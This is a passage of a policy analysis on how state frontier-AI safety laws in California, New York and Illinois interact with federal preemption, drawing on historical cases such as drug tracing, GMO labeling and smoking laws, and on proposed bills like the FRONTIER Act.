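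In 1988 Illinois passed licensing laws for people working with hazardous waste. Crane operators, for example, needed at least 4,000 hours of experience. The federal government then issued its own training standard for hazardous waste workers. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that, because Illinois had no approved plan, federal law preempted its requirements to the extent that they regulated worker safety. The state argued that they also protected the public, but the Court held that this did not save them.

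The Illinois laws would probably have survived if the federal standard had never taken effect. Once it did, their strictness did not help them, because the act has no general exception for stricter state rules. An "until" clause sets when the state must stop, and it can be combined with either a federal floor or a federal ceiling after that date.

#### Chemicals

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, passed in 2016, sometimes stops states from acting even before a federal rule exists. When the EPA decides that a chemical deserves priority, it evaluates the risk and publishes the scope of its evaluation. States then generally cannot adopt new restrictions on the uses and risks within that scope until the EPA publishes the evaluation or its deadline for doing so passes, whichever comes first.

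The EPA has three years to finish an evaluation after starting it, with a possible six-month extension. It publishes the scope within the first six months, so a pause should last no more than about three years. States may act again after the pause ends, until the agency issues a final rule or formally decides that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. They can also keep enforcing restrictions they adopted before the pause.

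Unlike the calorie law, the chemicals law limits how long a slow agency can block states. But the pause has a serious weakness. It applies to chemicals that the EPA considers a high priority for review, so states lose the power to adopt new protections when officials have the most reason for concern. An equivalent pause for AI would stop states from passing new rules on, say, theft of model weights while a federal agency studied the problem. That might be tolerable for six months, but frontier models change too much in three years for a pause of that length to be safe.

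### When preemption is temporary

Congress can also preempt state law for a fixed time. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have done so for three years from enactment, according to the section-by-section summary on Rep. Jay Obernolte's website. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the federal transparency and audit duties would also have ended after three years. If Congress renewed neither the preemption nor the duties, developers' federal duties would end at the same time as states regained their power to regulate.

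Suppose Congress had passed such a law on March 1, 2027. On March 1, 2030, the three state laws would probably apply again, with or without a preemption disclaimer like California's, because preemption does not repeal a state law. A state law that had repealed itself in 2027 would not return, leaving no frontier AI rule at either level.

Courts settled in the nineteenth century that state laws suspended by a federal law revive when the federal law is repealed. After Congress repealed the Bankruptcy Act of 1867, Maine's Supreme Judicial Court explained in *In re Damon* (1879) that the act had only suspended state insolvency laws, which revived at once when it ended. California's highest court reached the same result in *Boedefeld v. Reed* (1880), reasoning that a law can exist even while nobody is allowed to use it. The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Louisiana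 case, stating that even a state law passed while the federal act was in force would take effect once the act was repealed.

That last point might not help a state under the 2026 draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would have prohibited states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing the laws it covered. A state whose law had repealed itself might have been unable to pass a replacement until 2030, and the replacement would then need time to take effect. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. At that pace, a bill approved in June 2030 would not bind developers until January 2032.

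Developers could also argue that the words "continuing in effect" required states to repeal their laws outright. A court would probably reject that argument, because Congress would have little reason to end the ban after three years if it wanted the state laws permanently repealed.

If a temporary law also left the details to an agency, federal duties would become enforceable in September 2029 and expire in March 2030, using the timetable in the earlier example. Developers would be protected from state law for three years but have enforceable federal duties for only six months. Congress could fix this by starting the three-year term when enforcement begins.

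Revival can leave it unclear whether a state law covers incidents discovered during preemption. Suppose a developer discovered a critical safety incident on February 25, 2030, four days before preemption ended. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed by March 1, but California's 15-day deadline would not pass until March 12. California could claim that the developer owed it a report, while the developer could answer that it had no state duty when it discovered the incident. *In re Damon* quotes an earlier Massachusetts ruling that when that state's insolvency law revived, its restrictions covered acts committed during the suspension. That supports California, but a sentence in the statute would settle the question better than an insolvency case.

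A revived law also returns with its old text. The threshold of 10^26 operations, set in 2025, might cover far more companies in 2030 than legislators intended. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, worries more about the laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about the existing ones. He expects the later laws to matter more as AI becomes more capable, and a revival clause cannot restore laws that states never passed.

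### What a long overlap costs

If the state rule stays in force until the federal one works, companies will sometimes have to follow both. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the argument against this overlap, that a single federal baseline would reduce fragmentation and support innovation. The burden of following both rules varies a great deal from one duty to another.

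A second audit costs a developer much more than a second report on the same incident. If the six-monthly audits in the 2026 draft and the yearly ones in Illinois both applied for two years, a large developer would pay for six audits instead of four, unless one auditor could satisfy both laws. The auditors might also disagree about whether the developer's controls were adequate.

Uncertainty also burdens companies. The California Restaurant Association's *Menu Labeling Provisions* described its industry as in a "holding pattern" while restaurants waited for the federal calorie rules. They could not tell how those rules would fit with California's. Repealing the state law did not end the uncertainty, because restaurants still did not know when the federal rule would start or exactly what it would require. Ending a state rule early saves companies the cost of complying with it, but it doesn't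 help them know what to prepare for.

An overlap has these drawbacks, but it lets state officials compare the reports they receive with those the federal agency receives, and so judge whether the federal rule works. It also keeps the state's reporting system in use in case the federal one disappears.

State agencies may be slow to end an overlap with federal rules on their own. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the state programs, so an agency that accepted a federal substitute could lose part of its work and, under the Illinois clause, possibly its fees. None of the three state laws sets a deadline for considering a federal standard.

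A deadline for state agencies to decide would limit the cost to companies without creating a gap in regulation. In the dated example, agencies have the year between the final federal rules and their enforcement to decide. A state could require a decision by September 1, 2029, and let developers use the federal route provisionally if the agency missed that date, except for any duty that the federal rule plainly omits. Developers would then rarely have to follow both rules for long, and the state rule would still be available in 2031.

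## Whether state laws that come first speed up or stall Congress

A yielding clause has no effect until a federal standard exists, and the state law that contains it may make such a standard more or less likely. Supporters of interim state laws often say that these laws push Congress to act. A skeptic can reply that a working state law removes the urgency.

State laws could affect whether Congress acts, how soon, and how strong its law is, and these outcomes often don't go together. In September 2003 California banned commercial email sent without the recipient's consent. Congress passed a federal spam law within three months, but that law was much weaker and displaced most of the California ban on the day the ban was due to start. In 2004 California passed a law to trace prescription drugs from the factory to the pharmacy. Congress took nine years to replace it and then gave the industry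 another ten to build a full system.

### How a state law can push Congress

The best-known explanation is *defensive preemption*, in which companies that would rather not be regulated at all support a uniform federal standard because it overrides state laws they like even less. In a 1985 article on how environmental law became federal, E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that carmakers and the soft-coal industry helped bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws for this reason, as state rules were getting stricter and threatened to differ from one another.

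DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and form of federal regulation*, argued that environmentalists and state officials may also want a federal minimum standard, to curb pollution that crosses borders or competition between states for industry. Neither reason applies neatly to climate change, but they found that environmentalists still turned to Congress because state climate laws left them unsatisfied, while companies were asking Congress for a uniform rule. DeShazo and Freeman called this convergence "hitting the regulatory sweet spot".

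Companies and environmentalists both wanted a federal law, but companies usually want it to limit how strict states can be, while environmentalists usually want it to set a minimum that states can exceed. Their shared demand can therefore put a bill on the agenda without producing the votes to pass it. DeShazo and Freeman also thought that the form of a federal law depends mostly on factors other than state activity, such as the goals of the strongest interest groups. On their account, state laws influence the timing of federal legislation more than its content.

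In *Against Preemption*, law professor Roderick Hills (2007) argues that state laws can push Congress to act. Members of Congress represent a large and varied country, and they tend to avoid divisive subjects, leave them to agencies and concentrate on helping constituents. A state law that burdens business gives companies a reason to demand a federal statute, which forces the subject onto Congress's agenda. Hills concludes that courts should not readily infer that federal law preempts state law. Companies that can get rid of a state law in court have no need to ask Congress for a statute, so the public debate never happens.

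States can also give the federal government text to copy. According to SAE International, the engineers' association, California did this with its first vehicle emission standards. Copying saves work and shows that companies can meet a rule, but it does not prove that the rule is good. *Before the Muskie Act*, a history of early emissions law from Ate Up With Motor, describes a California program that had many problems and fell short of its supporters' hopes.

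A state law can also reduce the pressure on Congress, because people who have won protection from their state may stop campaigning for a federal law. Disclosure rules could have this effect even in states without them, because anyone can read a safety framework published for California.

Once states have passed their own laws, state officials may defend them. In 2015, when Congress was considering a national rule on data breaches, 47 state attorneys general asked it not to preempt state breach laws.

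### What a yielding clause does to the pressure

Suppose a developer spends $3 million a year on several states' reporting rules and would spend $1 million a year under a federal reporting system. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the federal rule costs less than the state ones. The table shows the developer's yearly cost, assuming that the states' deemed-compliance clauses cover all the reporting duties and that state officials accept the federal rule.

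| Situation | Cost without a clause | Cost with a deemed-compliance clause |
|---|---|---|
| State rules only | $3 million | $3 million |
| State rules and a federal floor | $4 million | $1 million |
| Federal ceiling | $1 million | $1 million |
| State rules and voluntary federal guidance | $3 million | $1 million |

Without a clause, the developer would pay $1 million a year more under a federal floor and save $2 million under a ceiling, so it has good reason to oppose the floor and lobby for the ceiling. With a clause, it saves $2 million either way. It then has less reason to oppose a floor, the design that supporters of state laws usually want, and as much to gain from a federal statute as it would without the clause.

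The last row shows the danger for federal legislation. If state officials accept voluntary guidance as a substitute, the developer pays only $1 million, and a federal statute would save it nothing more. The California and New York clauses allow officials to accept guidance, while the Illinois audit condition probably rules it out. A state legislature that wants to keep companies interested in a federal statute could accept only statutes and binding regulations, but it would give up the relief that guidance could provide in the years before Congress acts.

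Real companies also care about things the table leaves out. The California and New York clauses cover only incident reporting, so a developer would still save money if Congress preempted the rest of those laws. A company may also want a federal ceiling mainly to block future state laws, which no clause in an existing state law can do.

If a state law repeals itself once any federal law on the subject passes, companies don't need to win a preemption clause, only a federal law that meets the trigger, however weak. Supporters of the state law have a reason to block a weak federal bill, because its passage would end the state law. A self-repeal clause could therefore make companies more eager for federal legislation and supporters more wary of it. An equivalence test reduces that wariness, because a weak federal law would then end the state law only if Congress preempted it.

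### Evidence from smoking laws

Statistical evidence on Congress is scarce because there is only one Congress. Researchers have more data on state legislatures, because hundreds of cities pass laws before their states do. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, studied whether city smoking laws made state laws more or less likely. They call it a *snowball effect* when each city law raises the chance of a state law, and a *pressure valve effect* when city laws satisfy the people who wanted action and so lower that chance.

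They examined laws restricting smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and the sale of cigarettes outside their original packs. The data covered all fifty states and every city with more than 50,000 residents, from 1975 to 2000. For each year in which a state did not yet have a given law, they recorded whether it passed one and what share of its people already lived under a city version, which gave them 2,256 observations. They also controlled for the strength of the tobacco and health lobbies, neighboring states' laws and the ideology of the state government, among other factors.

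On average, city laws had no detectable effect. The average hid two opposite effects, which appeared when Shipan and Volden separated states by the professionalism of their legislatures. They used an index that compares a legislature's pay, staff and time in session with those of Congress, which scores 1. In their model, the effect of city laws on the chance of a state law depends on

−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism,

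which is negative below a score of about 0.32 and positive above it. Allowing for uncertainty, they were confident of a pressure valve effect below 0.20 and of a snowball effect above 0.52. Pressure valves predominated in just over half of the states, and the two effects roughly canceled out in about another third.

The restaurant results show how large the difference could be. Here Shipan and Volden used legislators' pay in place of the index.

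| Legislators' yearly pay | Chance of a state restaurant law each year, with no city laws | The same chance, with half the population under city laws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

A yearly chance of 2% amounts to about 18% over ten years, while a yearly chance of 16% amounts to more than 80%.

The effect of city laws also depended on the strength of health lobbies. Each additional 1% of the population under city laws lowered the odds of a state law by more than 3% where health groups were weak in the state capital, but raised them by just over 2% where health groups were among the ten most influential lobbies. This result is less certain because, when Shipan and Volden analyzed the three kinds of law separately, it was statistically significant only for laws on sales outside the original pack.

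The study provides little evidence about a legislature with Congress's score of 1, because hardly any state legislature comes close to it. The formula would put Congress far into the snowball range, but that is an extrapolation. Most bills in the Senate also need 60 of 100 votes, an obstacle that few state legislatures impose on ordinary legislation. The lesson about advocates is safer to apply to Congress. A group that stops after winning in Sacramento puts less pressure on Congress than one that goes on to campaign in Washington.

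The study also measured whether a state passed a law, but not how strong the law was. Some of the state laws barred cities from regulating. Too few did so for Shipan and Volden to study them separately, and they left preemption for later work. Preemption is the outcome that matters most to companies that want a uniform rule in order to override stricter ones. A weak state law that displaced strong city rules would count in these figures as evidence of the snowball effect.

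The federal government also influences the states. The odds that a state would limit cigarette sales outside the original pack tripled after Congress passed the Synar Amendment in 1992, under which states could lose some federal funds if they failed to keep cigarettes from minors. Discussion in Congress can have an effect even without a law. The USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* summarizes a 2015 study by McCann, Shipan and Volden of how states responded to national discussions. In states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, those discussions made a state law less likely, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would handle the issue for them.

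This makes the order of events harder to interpret. If state laws prompt hearings in Congress, and those hearings encourage some states and discourage others, then a state law followed by a federal one may be part of a longer exchange in which neither level simply caused the other to act. Shipan and Volden could cite only two earlier studies, from 1992 and 1999, of policies spreading from the states to the federal government.

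### Rival explanations of the air pollution laws

The federal Clean Air Act, the case that Elliott and his coauthors relied on, has other explanations. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) attributes the act to competition between regions. By 1970 people in the older industrial states were rich enough to demand cleaner air, and their states were already regulating. Federal minimum standards imposed costs on less developed states that might otherwise have lured their factories away, so industry and labor in the polluted states joined environmentalists in supporting the law. On this theory, the same local demand produced both the state laws and the later federal one, and the state laws need not have pushed anyone into supporting federal action.

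Law professor William Andreen (2012) disagrees about the facts. He found that state and local efforts before 1970 were fragmentary and mostly ineffective, and that the major progress came afterward. If he is right, the states' failure to solve the problem explains the federal law better than any burden their rules placed on industry.

Neither account refutes defensive preemption, which Elliott and his coauthors used mainly to explain the federal laws of 1965 and 1967. They explained the 1970 act largely by politicians competing for credit. Even the 1965 law had more than one cause, because California's experience had produced an expert who wanted federal action as well as an industry that wanted relief. When Senator Edmund Muskie's hearings opened in April 1965, an official from President Lyndon Johnson's administration called federal vehicle controls premature, according to the University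 of Delaware Library. S. Smith Griswold, a California air pollution officer, wrote to Muskie urging him to press ahead, and Congress passed the law in October.

### Ten cases

The table lists six subjects on which Congress followed the states and four on which it has not passed a general law. The gap is the time from the earliest state or local action listed to the federal statute. "None known" means that no yielding clause appears to have played a part.

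| Subject | State or local action | Federal law | Gap | Federal law compared with the state's | Yielding or trigger clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | California, 1960 | October 1965 | 5 years | Similar limits, nationwide | None known |
| Appliance efficiency | California, 1974 | March 1987 | 13 years | New to most states; stopped most stricter state rules | None known |
| Spam | Nevada, 1997; California, 2003 | December 2003 | 6 years; 3 months | Weaker than California's | None known |
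| Drug tracing | California, 2004 | November 2013 | 9 years | More data on each package, but much later | Yes; the state rule ended when Congress acted |
| Plastic microbeads | Illinois, June 2014 | December 2015 | 18 months | Stronger than Illinois's | None known |
| Labels on genetically modified food | Connecticut, 2013; Maine and Vermont, 2014 | July 2016 | 3 years; 2 years | Weaker than Vermont's | Connecticut's and Maine's laws waited for other states; Vermont's did not |
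| Recombinant DNA research | Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1977 | None | | | Local rule built on federal guidelines |
| Data-breach notices | California, 2002 | No general law | | | Many states accept compliance with federal banking or health rules |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | No general law | | | Preemption disclaimer; exemptions for data under some federal laws |
| Climate | Northeastern governors, 2005; California, 2006 | No general limit on emissions | | | Governors' promise to join a comparable federal program |

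Congress also followed California on calorie labels, with the long delay in enforcement already described.

#### Drug tracing

Of these cases, drug tracing comes closest to showing how a yielding clause works. California's law required an electronic *pedigree*, a record of every sale of a drug from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. Officials and legislators postponed the requirement several times. The 2008 version, according to the trade magazine PharmTech, required manufacturers to have pedigrees by 2015 for half of the drugs they sold in the state. Wholesalers would follow in July 2016 and pharmacies in July 2017.

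Section 4034.1 of the state's Business and Professions Code made these requirements inoperative on the effective date of federal legislation about pedigrees or *serialization* (giving each package a unique number). The clause was in place well before Congress acted. Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) already marks the timetable for manufacturers as "Conditionally inoperative" under that section.

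The clause did not reduce the industry's interest in Congress. Pink Sheet's *Track-and-Trace Deal’s Failure Leaves California In Control Of Agenda* reported that after a federal deal collapsed, industry groups kept looking for a bill that would preempt state laws, while companies had to prepare for California's. This is the result to expect from the cost comparison, because the clause gave companies no relief from the state's deadlines until a federal law existed.

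The deadlines would have had more force if the state had kept to them. The trade publication Healthcare Packaging wrote that the repeated delays had encouraged companies to hold off, hoping for another postponement or a federal override. Including a clause on how the state rule will end may strengthen that hope.

Supporters of the federal bill made both standard arguments: companies wanted relief from strict state laws, and police wanted minimum rules in lax states. In the House debate of June 3, 2013, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, said the bill would replace a "patchwork of multiple State laws". He also cited a letter from a deputy sheriffs' association, which warned that criminals could exploit the differences between states and concentrate on those with no rules. Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, objected that the bill fell far short of its goal.

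California's regulators also had mixed views. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *E-Pedigree Committee Meeting Minutes* (2013) record strong support for one standard in all fifty states, along with concern that the federal bill would delay implementation by ten years. The committee also heard that Turkey had started a similar system in January 2010 after about a year of technical work, although it took another six months to get all the technology in place. Turkey's experience makes it harder to argue that the industry needed a decade, though the American market is much larger.

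President Barack Obama signed the *Drug Quality and Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2013) on November 27, 2013, and California's rules became inoperative that day. The clause made no difference to when the rules lapsed, because the federal act preempted them at the same moment. The act barred states from keeping any tracing requirement "inconsistent with, more stringent than, or in addition to" the federal ones (quoted in RFID Journal's *What Is the Status of the California E-pedigree Program for Pharmaceuticals?*). California's legislature later repealed most of the lapsed provisions, as LegiScan's *CA SB600* shows.

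The federal act was stricter than California's law in one respect, because it required each package to carry its lot number and expiration date in a machine-readable code, as well as the product code and serial number that California required. But its schedule was far slower. Manufacturers had until November 2017 to add the codes, and full electronic tracing of each package was not due until November 2023. The Food and Drug Administration then postponed enforcement of both.

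An unrelated disaster also helped the bill pass. In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people. In response, Congress tightened the rules on pharmacies that mix their own drugs, and it included the tracing system in the same act. Without the outbreak, California's 2015 deadline might still have forced a federal law, or the state might have postponed the deadline again.

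#### Genetically modified food

The food-labeling laws are the closest case to a controlled comparison, because three states in one region passed similar rules within about a year. Connecticut's law, signed in December 2013, would take effect only after four other states, including one bordering Connecticut, had passed similar laws, and only if the northeastern states with such laws had a combined population of more than 20 million. Maine's would take effect only after at least five contiguous states, including Maine, had passed such laws. Neither state's conditions were met, so neither law cost food companies anything.

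Vermont, with about 600,000 residents, instead set a start date of July 1, 2016, for its law. In July 2015 the House passed a bill to override state labeling laws and leave labels voluntary. The Senate blocked a similar bill in March 2016. Within days, several large food companies announced that they would label their products nationwide rather than make separate packages for Vermont. On July 7, six days after the Vermont law took effect, the Senate passed a compromise that made disclosure mandatory, and the president signed it on July 29.

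The comparison suggests that Congress responds when a state law will impose costs on companies from a set date. The laws in Connecticut and Maine may still have helped show that the idea was popular, but they set no deadline that companies needed Congress to remove.

Vermont's labeling law hastened a federal one, but the federal law was weaker. It let companies disclose through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, and the Agriculture Department did not require compliance until January 2022. It also preempted state labeling laws as soon as it passed, four weeks after Vermont's took effect, so for five and a half years no state or federal law required the labels.

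Some state laws take effect only after other governments act, whereas a law with a yielding clause applies until Congress acts. LeClercq (2025) studies state bills that conflict with federal law and take effect only when other states enact the same bill and Congress amends the federal law, an approach she calls "persuasive resistance". Florida's 2018 law adopting year-round daylight saving time likewise takes effect only if Congress permits it. Because these laws burden no one while they wait, they have to rely on persuasion, while a law with a yielding clause can impose costs from its first day.

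#### Spam, microbeads and appliances

California's spam law would have required senders to get consent first and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The federal CAN-SPAM Act, which passed before California's law took effect, allowed marketers to send commercial email until the recipient asked them to stop. It preempted most state rules on commercial email, except those against deception. For companies that sent marketing email lawfully, the federal law was far cheaper to follow than California's. The Senate passed its version 97–0 a month after California's governor signed the state ban. But senators had already introduced the bill that April, so California's law at most sped up its passage.

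The federal law on microbeads, the tiny plastic particles in face scrubs and toothpaste, went further than the state law that came first. Illinois banned only beads that were not biodegradable, and its limits on manufacture began at the end of 2017. Congress banned all plastic beads in rinse-off cosmetics and stopped their manufacture in July 2017. Large manufacturers had already promised to phase the beads out, so a strict national law cost them little and protected them from differing state bans.

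After several states followed California in setting appliance standards, manufacturers and environmental groups negotiated a joint proposal. President Ronald Reagan vetoed the first version in 1986 and signed a slightly revised one in 1987. The act preempted most state standards, but if the Energy Department failed to publish new refrigerator standards before 1990, the standards California adopted in 1984 would apply in that state from 1993. The department published its rule in November 1989. States that fear a slow agency could ask Congress for a similar fallback.

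#### Subjects with no general federal law

The four remaining cases had different obstacles. In 1977 the city of Cambridge regulated experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined DNA from different organisms. Its rules built on guidelines that the National Institutes of Health had issued for federally funded research. Many scientists at first welcomed the idea of a federal law that would prevent a patchwork of local ones. Congress considered several bills, but some seemed likely to be stricter than the local rules, and new evidence suggested that the research was less dangerous than people had feared. Scientists turned against legislation, and the bills died. Defensive preemption works only if the regulated group expects the federal rule to be less burdensome than the rules it already faces.

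State data breach laws appear to have reduced demand for a federal one. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Many of these laws treat a bank that follows federal regulators' guidance on breaches as complying with the state rule, and some do the same for health companies. These deemed-compliance clauses relieved industries that might otherwise have lobbied hardest for a national law. But retailers and other companies without that relief have wanted one for two decades, and disputes over preemption have repeatedly stopped it. The clauses may have contributed to the delay, but they can hardly be the whole explanation.

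California's consumer privacy law became an obstacle to a federal one. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill 53 to 2. California officials objected that it would preempt their stronger law, and Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House and a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections. It never reached a vote on the House floor. The preemption disclaimer in California's law did not ease the dispute, because Californians were worried about losing their law to federal preemption.

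Climate change is the hardest case for the theory that state laws prompt Congress to act. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass a cap-and-trade system, which limits emissions and lets companies trade permits. Many states had acted, companies wanted uniformity, and northeastern governors had promised to move their states into a comparable federal program. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill that would have suspended state trading systems from 2012 through 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

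Johnston's explanation is that most states would have lost from such a law in the short and medium term, because most burned coal and gas and would have been at a disadvantage to states with plenty of hydroelectric and nuclear power. If he is right, state laws could bring a bill to Congress without changing how many states would lose from it.

States and cities could also seek federal regulation through the courts instead of Congress. Wallach (2016) traces the lawsuit in which they and other petitioners sought regulation of greenhouse gases under the existing Clean Air Act. They lost in the appeals court in 2005 and won in the Supreme Court in 2007. Federal rules followed without a new statute, so counting only acts of Congress would understate what the states achieved.

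### Reading the cases with care

The table is weak evidence that yielding clauses stall Congress. All four subjects without a general federal law have some provision that defers to federal rules, compared with only one of the six on which Congress acted. But the provisions vary widely, from a governors' promise to exemptions for banks, and only some of them relieved anyone of a state duty. Such clauses are also easier to find in recent laws that lawyers still write about than in a 1974 statute on appliances.

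These ten cases are also well known because of how they turned out. Histories tend to cover state laws that led to famous federal ones, or subjects on which Congress conspicuously failed to act. They seldom cover the many subjects that states regulate without anyone expecting a federal law, such as barber licensing, which nearly every state requires. A fair estimate of how often state laws lead to federal action would include such subjects, and the share would probably be much lower than six in ten.

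The choice of dates can also mislead. For spam, the gap between state and federal law is six years counting from Nevada's law and three months counting from California's. Mandatory food labels came more than seven years after Vermont's governor signed the state law, but food labeling looks like a quick success if the count stops on the day Congress passed its law.

A better study would choose a period and list every subject that a state regulated before Congress did. It would record what each state law cost companies, whether the law yielded to federal rules, and what Congress had done ten years later. Even then, yielding clauses could often precede federal laws without having caused them, because legislators are more likely to write one when they already expect Congress to act, as they may have done with drug tracing.

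The cases support a few narrower judgments. In the one case where Congress triggered a clause ending a state's rule, companies had kept lobbying for a federal law beforehand. Connecticut and Maine made their labeling laws wait for other states, and Vermont's fixed date was what pressed Congress to act. Data breach laws that accepted compliance with existing federal rules relieved banks but did not bring a general federal law closer. A legislature that wants to keep pressure on Congress should therefore let its rule take effect on a fixed date and grant relief only when a suitable federal rule binds companies.

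## What Congress has proposed for frontier AI

A state that accepts only binding federal rules in place of its own must wait for Congress to write them or authorize an agency to do so. By December 2026, Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier AI, but members had proposed several sets. The proposals differ most in what they would leave to the states.

| Proposal | Federal duties for frontier developers | What states could still do | Position in late 2026 |
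|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | Enforce general laws and laws that help AI | The Senate removed it from a budget bill |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Regulate AI after its release, and regain the rest after three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The same, plus federal emergency orders | Regulate outside transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced in the House, not passed |
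| Senate draft (September 2026) | A duty to design against catastrophic risk | Unclear, but it would override state AI laws | No published text in September |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline (November 2026) | A federal minimum | Pass stricter laws | Outline |

Many other AI bills in Congress would not affect the state frontier laws. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists, for example, a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, which the Senate passed in January 2026, and a bill to ban deceptive AI media in federal elections.

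### Bans with nothing in their place

Republicans tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to the summer 2025 budget bill. It would have restricted states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Negotiators cut its length from ten years to five, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The 99 included Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican and the moratorium's leading advocate, who voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, so the count overstates opposition to preemption.

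The moratorium would not have required developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. Bullock describes it as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

In late 2025, supporters tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Republicans left the block out of that bill too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Some Republicans had wanted to exempt state laws that protect children or prevent fraud. The dispute had also reached election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, planned to spend many millions of dollars on ads against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

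### What the White House has done

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order created a task force to sue states, attached conditions to federal funds, and directed his advisers to draft legislation. The White House published a framework for Congress in March 2026.

That framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, their zoning powers, and control over their own governments' use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

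The interstate argument is strong against a state product duty and much weaker against a duty to send California a report.

The task force does not appear to have sued over the California, New York or Illinois frontier law as of early December 2026. Any suit would have to rely on the Constitution or existing federal statutes, because Congress has not preempted these laws.

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, in which developers share certain models with the government before release so that officials can test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not change state laws.

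### A three-year ban with federal safety rules

*The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have given critics of state regulation a three-year ban on any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, Section 121). In return, safety advocates would have gotten federal rules requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors.

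The draft defined development as what a developer does before it makes a model available. This included choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. The draft would have left in place state laws on activities during or after deployment, along with general laws and the common law.

Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", Roll Call reported. It also expected the draft to preempt AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on content watermarking.

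The draft was less clear about incident reports. If a developer had lost control of a model it released a year earlier and someone had died, California could have argued that the draft protected its reporting rule because the rule applied to activities after deployment. If a court agreed, the developer would have owed reports to both governments, so the state's deemed-compliance clause would still have been useful.

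Bullock thinks the ban would have reached much further than the three frontier laws. He expects courts would have looked at a state law's practical effect, regardless of its wording. The Supreme Court took that approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban worked as such a rule.

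By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law might count as a rule about development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock says the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. He would accept Congress displacing state rules on catastrophic risk if it left other state rules alone and replaced the displaced ones with strong federal rules.

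### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors moved toward that trade in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23, 2026. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and had recorded no further action by September.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The bill's summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still pass general laws, protect minors from AI harms, and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI.

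Several critics of the June draft welcomed the change. Nat Purser, policy director of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* is also favorable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the ban on state laws would start immediately, while the federal market for auditors would take years to build, and that the ban had no end date. It also warned that loose drafting could block state laws on AI harms to patients and consumers.

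The bill's text supports all three objections. Suppose Congress had passed it on March 1, 2027. States would have lost the power to enforce their framework rules that day, but existing developers would have had until March 1, 2028, to publish a framework under the federal law. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers would have had a year from the first suitable license to hire an auditor, probably until the second half of 2028 or later.

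The drafting problem is clearest in the incident reporting provision. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines that subject to include reports to a state of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting the incidents to those involving frontier models or catastrophic risk. A state could therefore have trouble requiring the maker of a small medical model to report errors that injured patients. The federal reporting duty would not apply to that company either, so this would be another case of null preemption.

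The bill's coverage could also shrink over time. The Commerce Department could raise but not lower the computing threshold for a frontier model and the revenue and spending thresholds for large developers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them.

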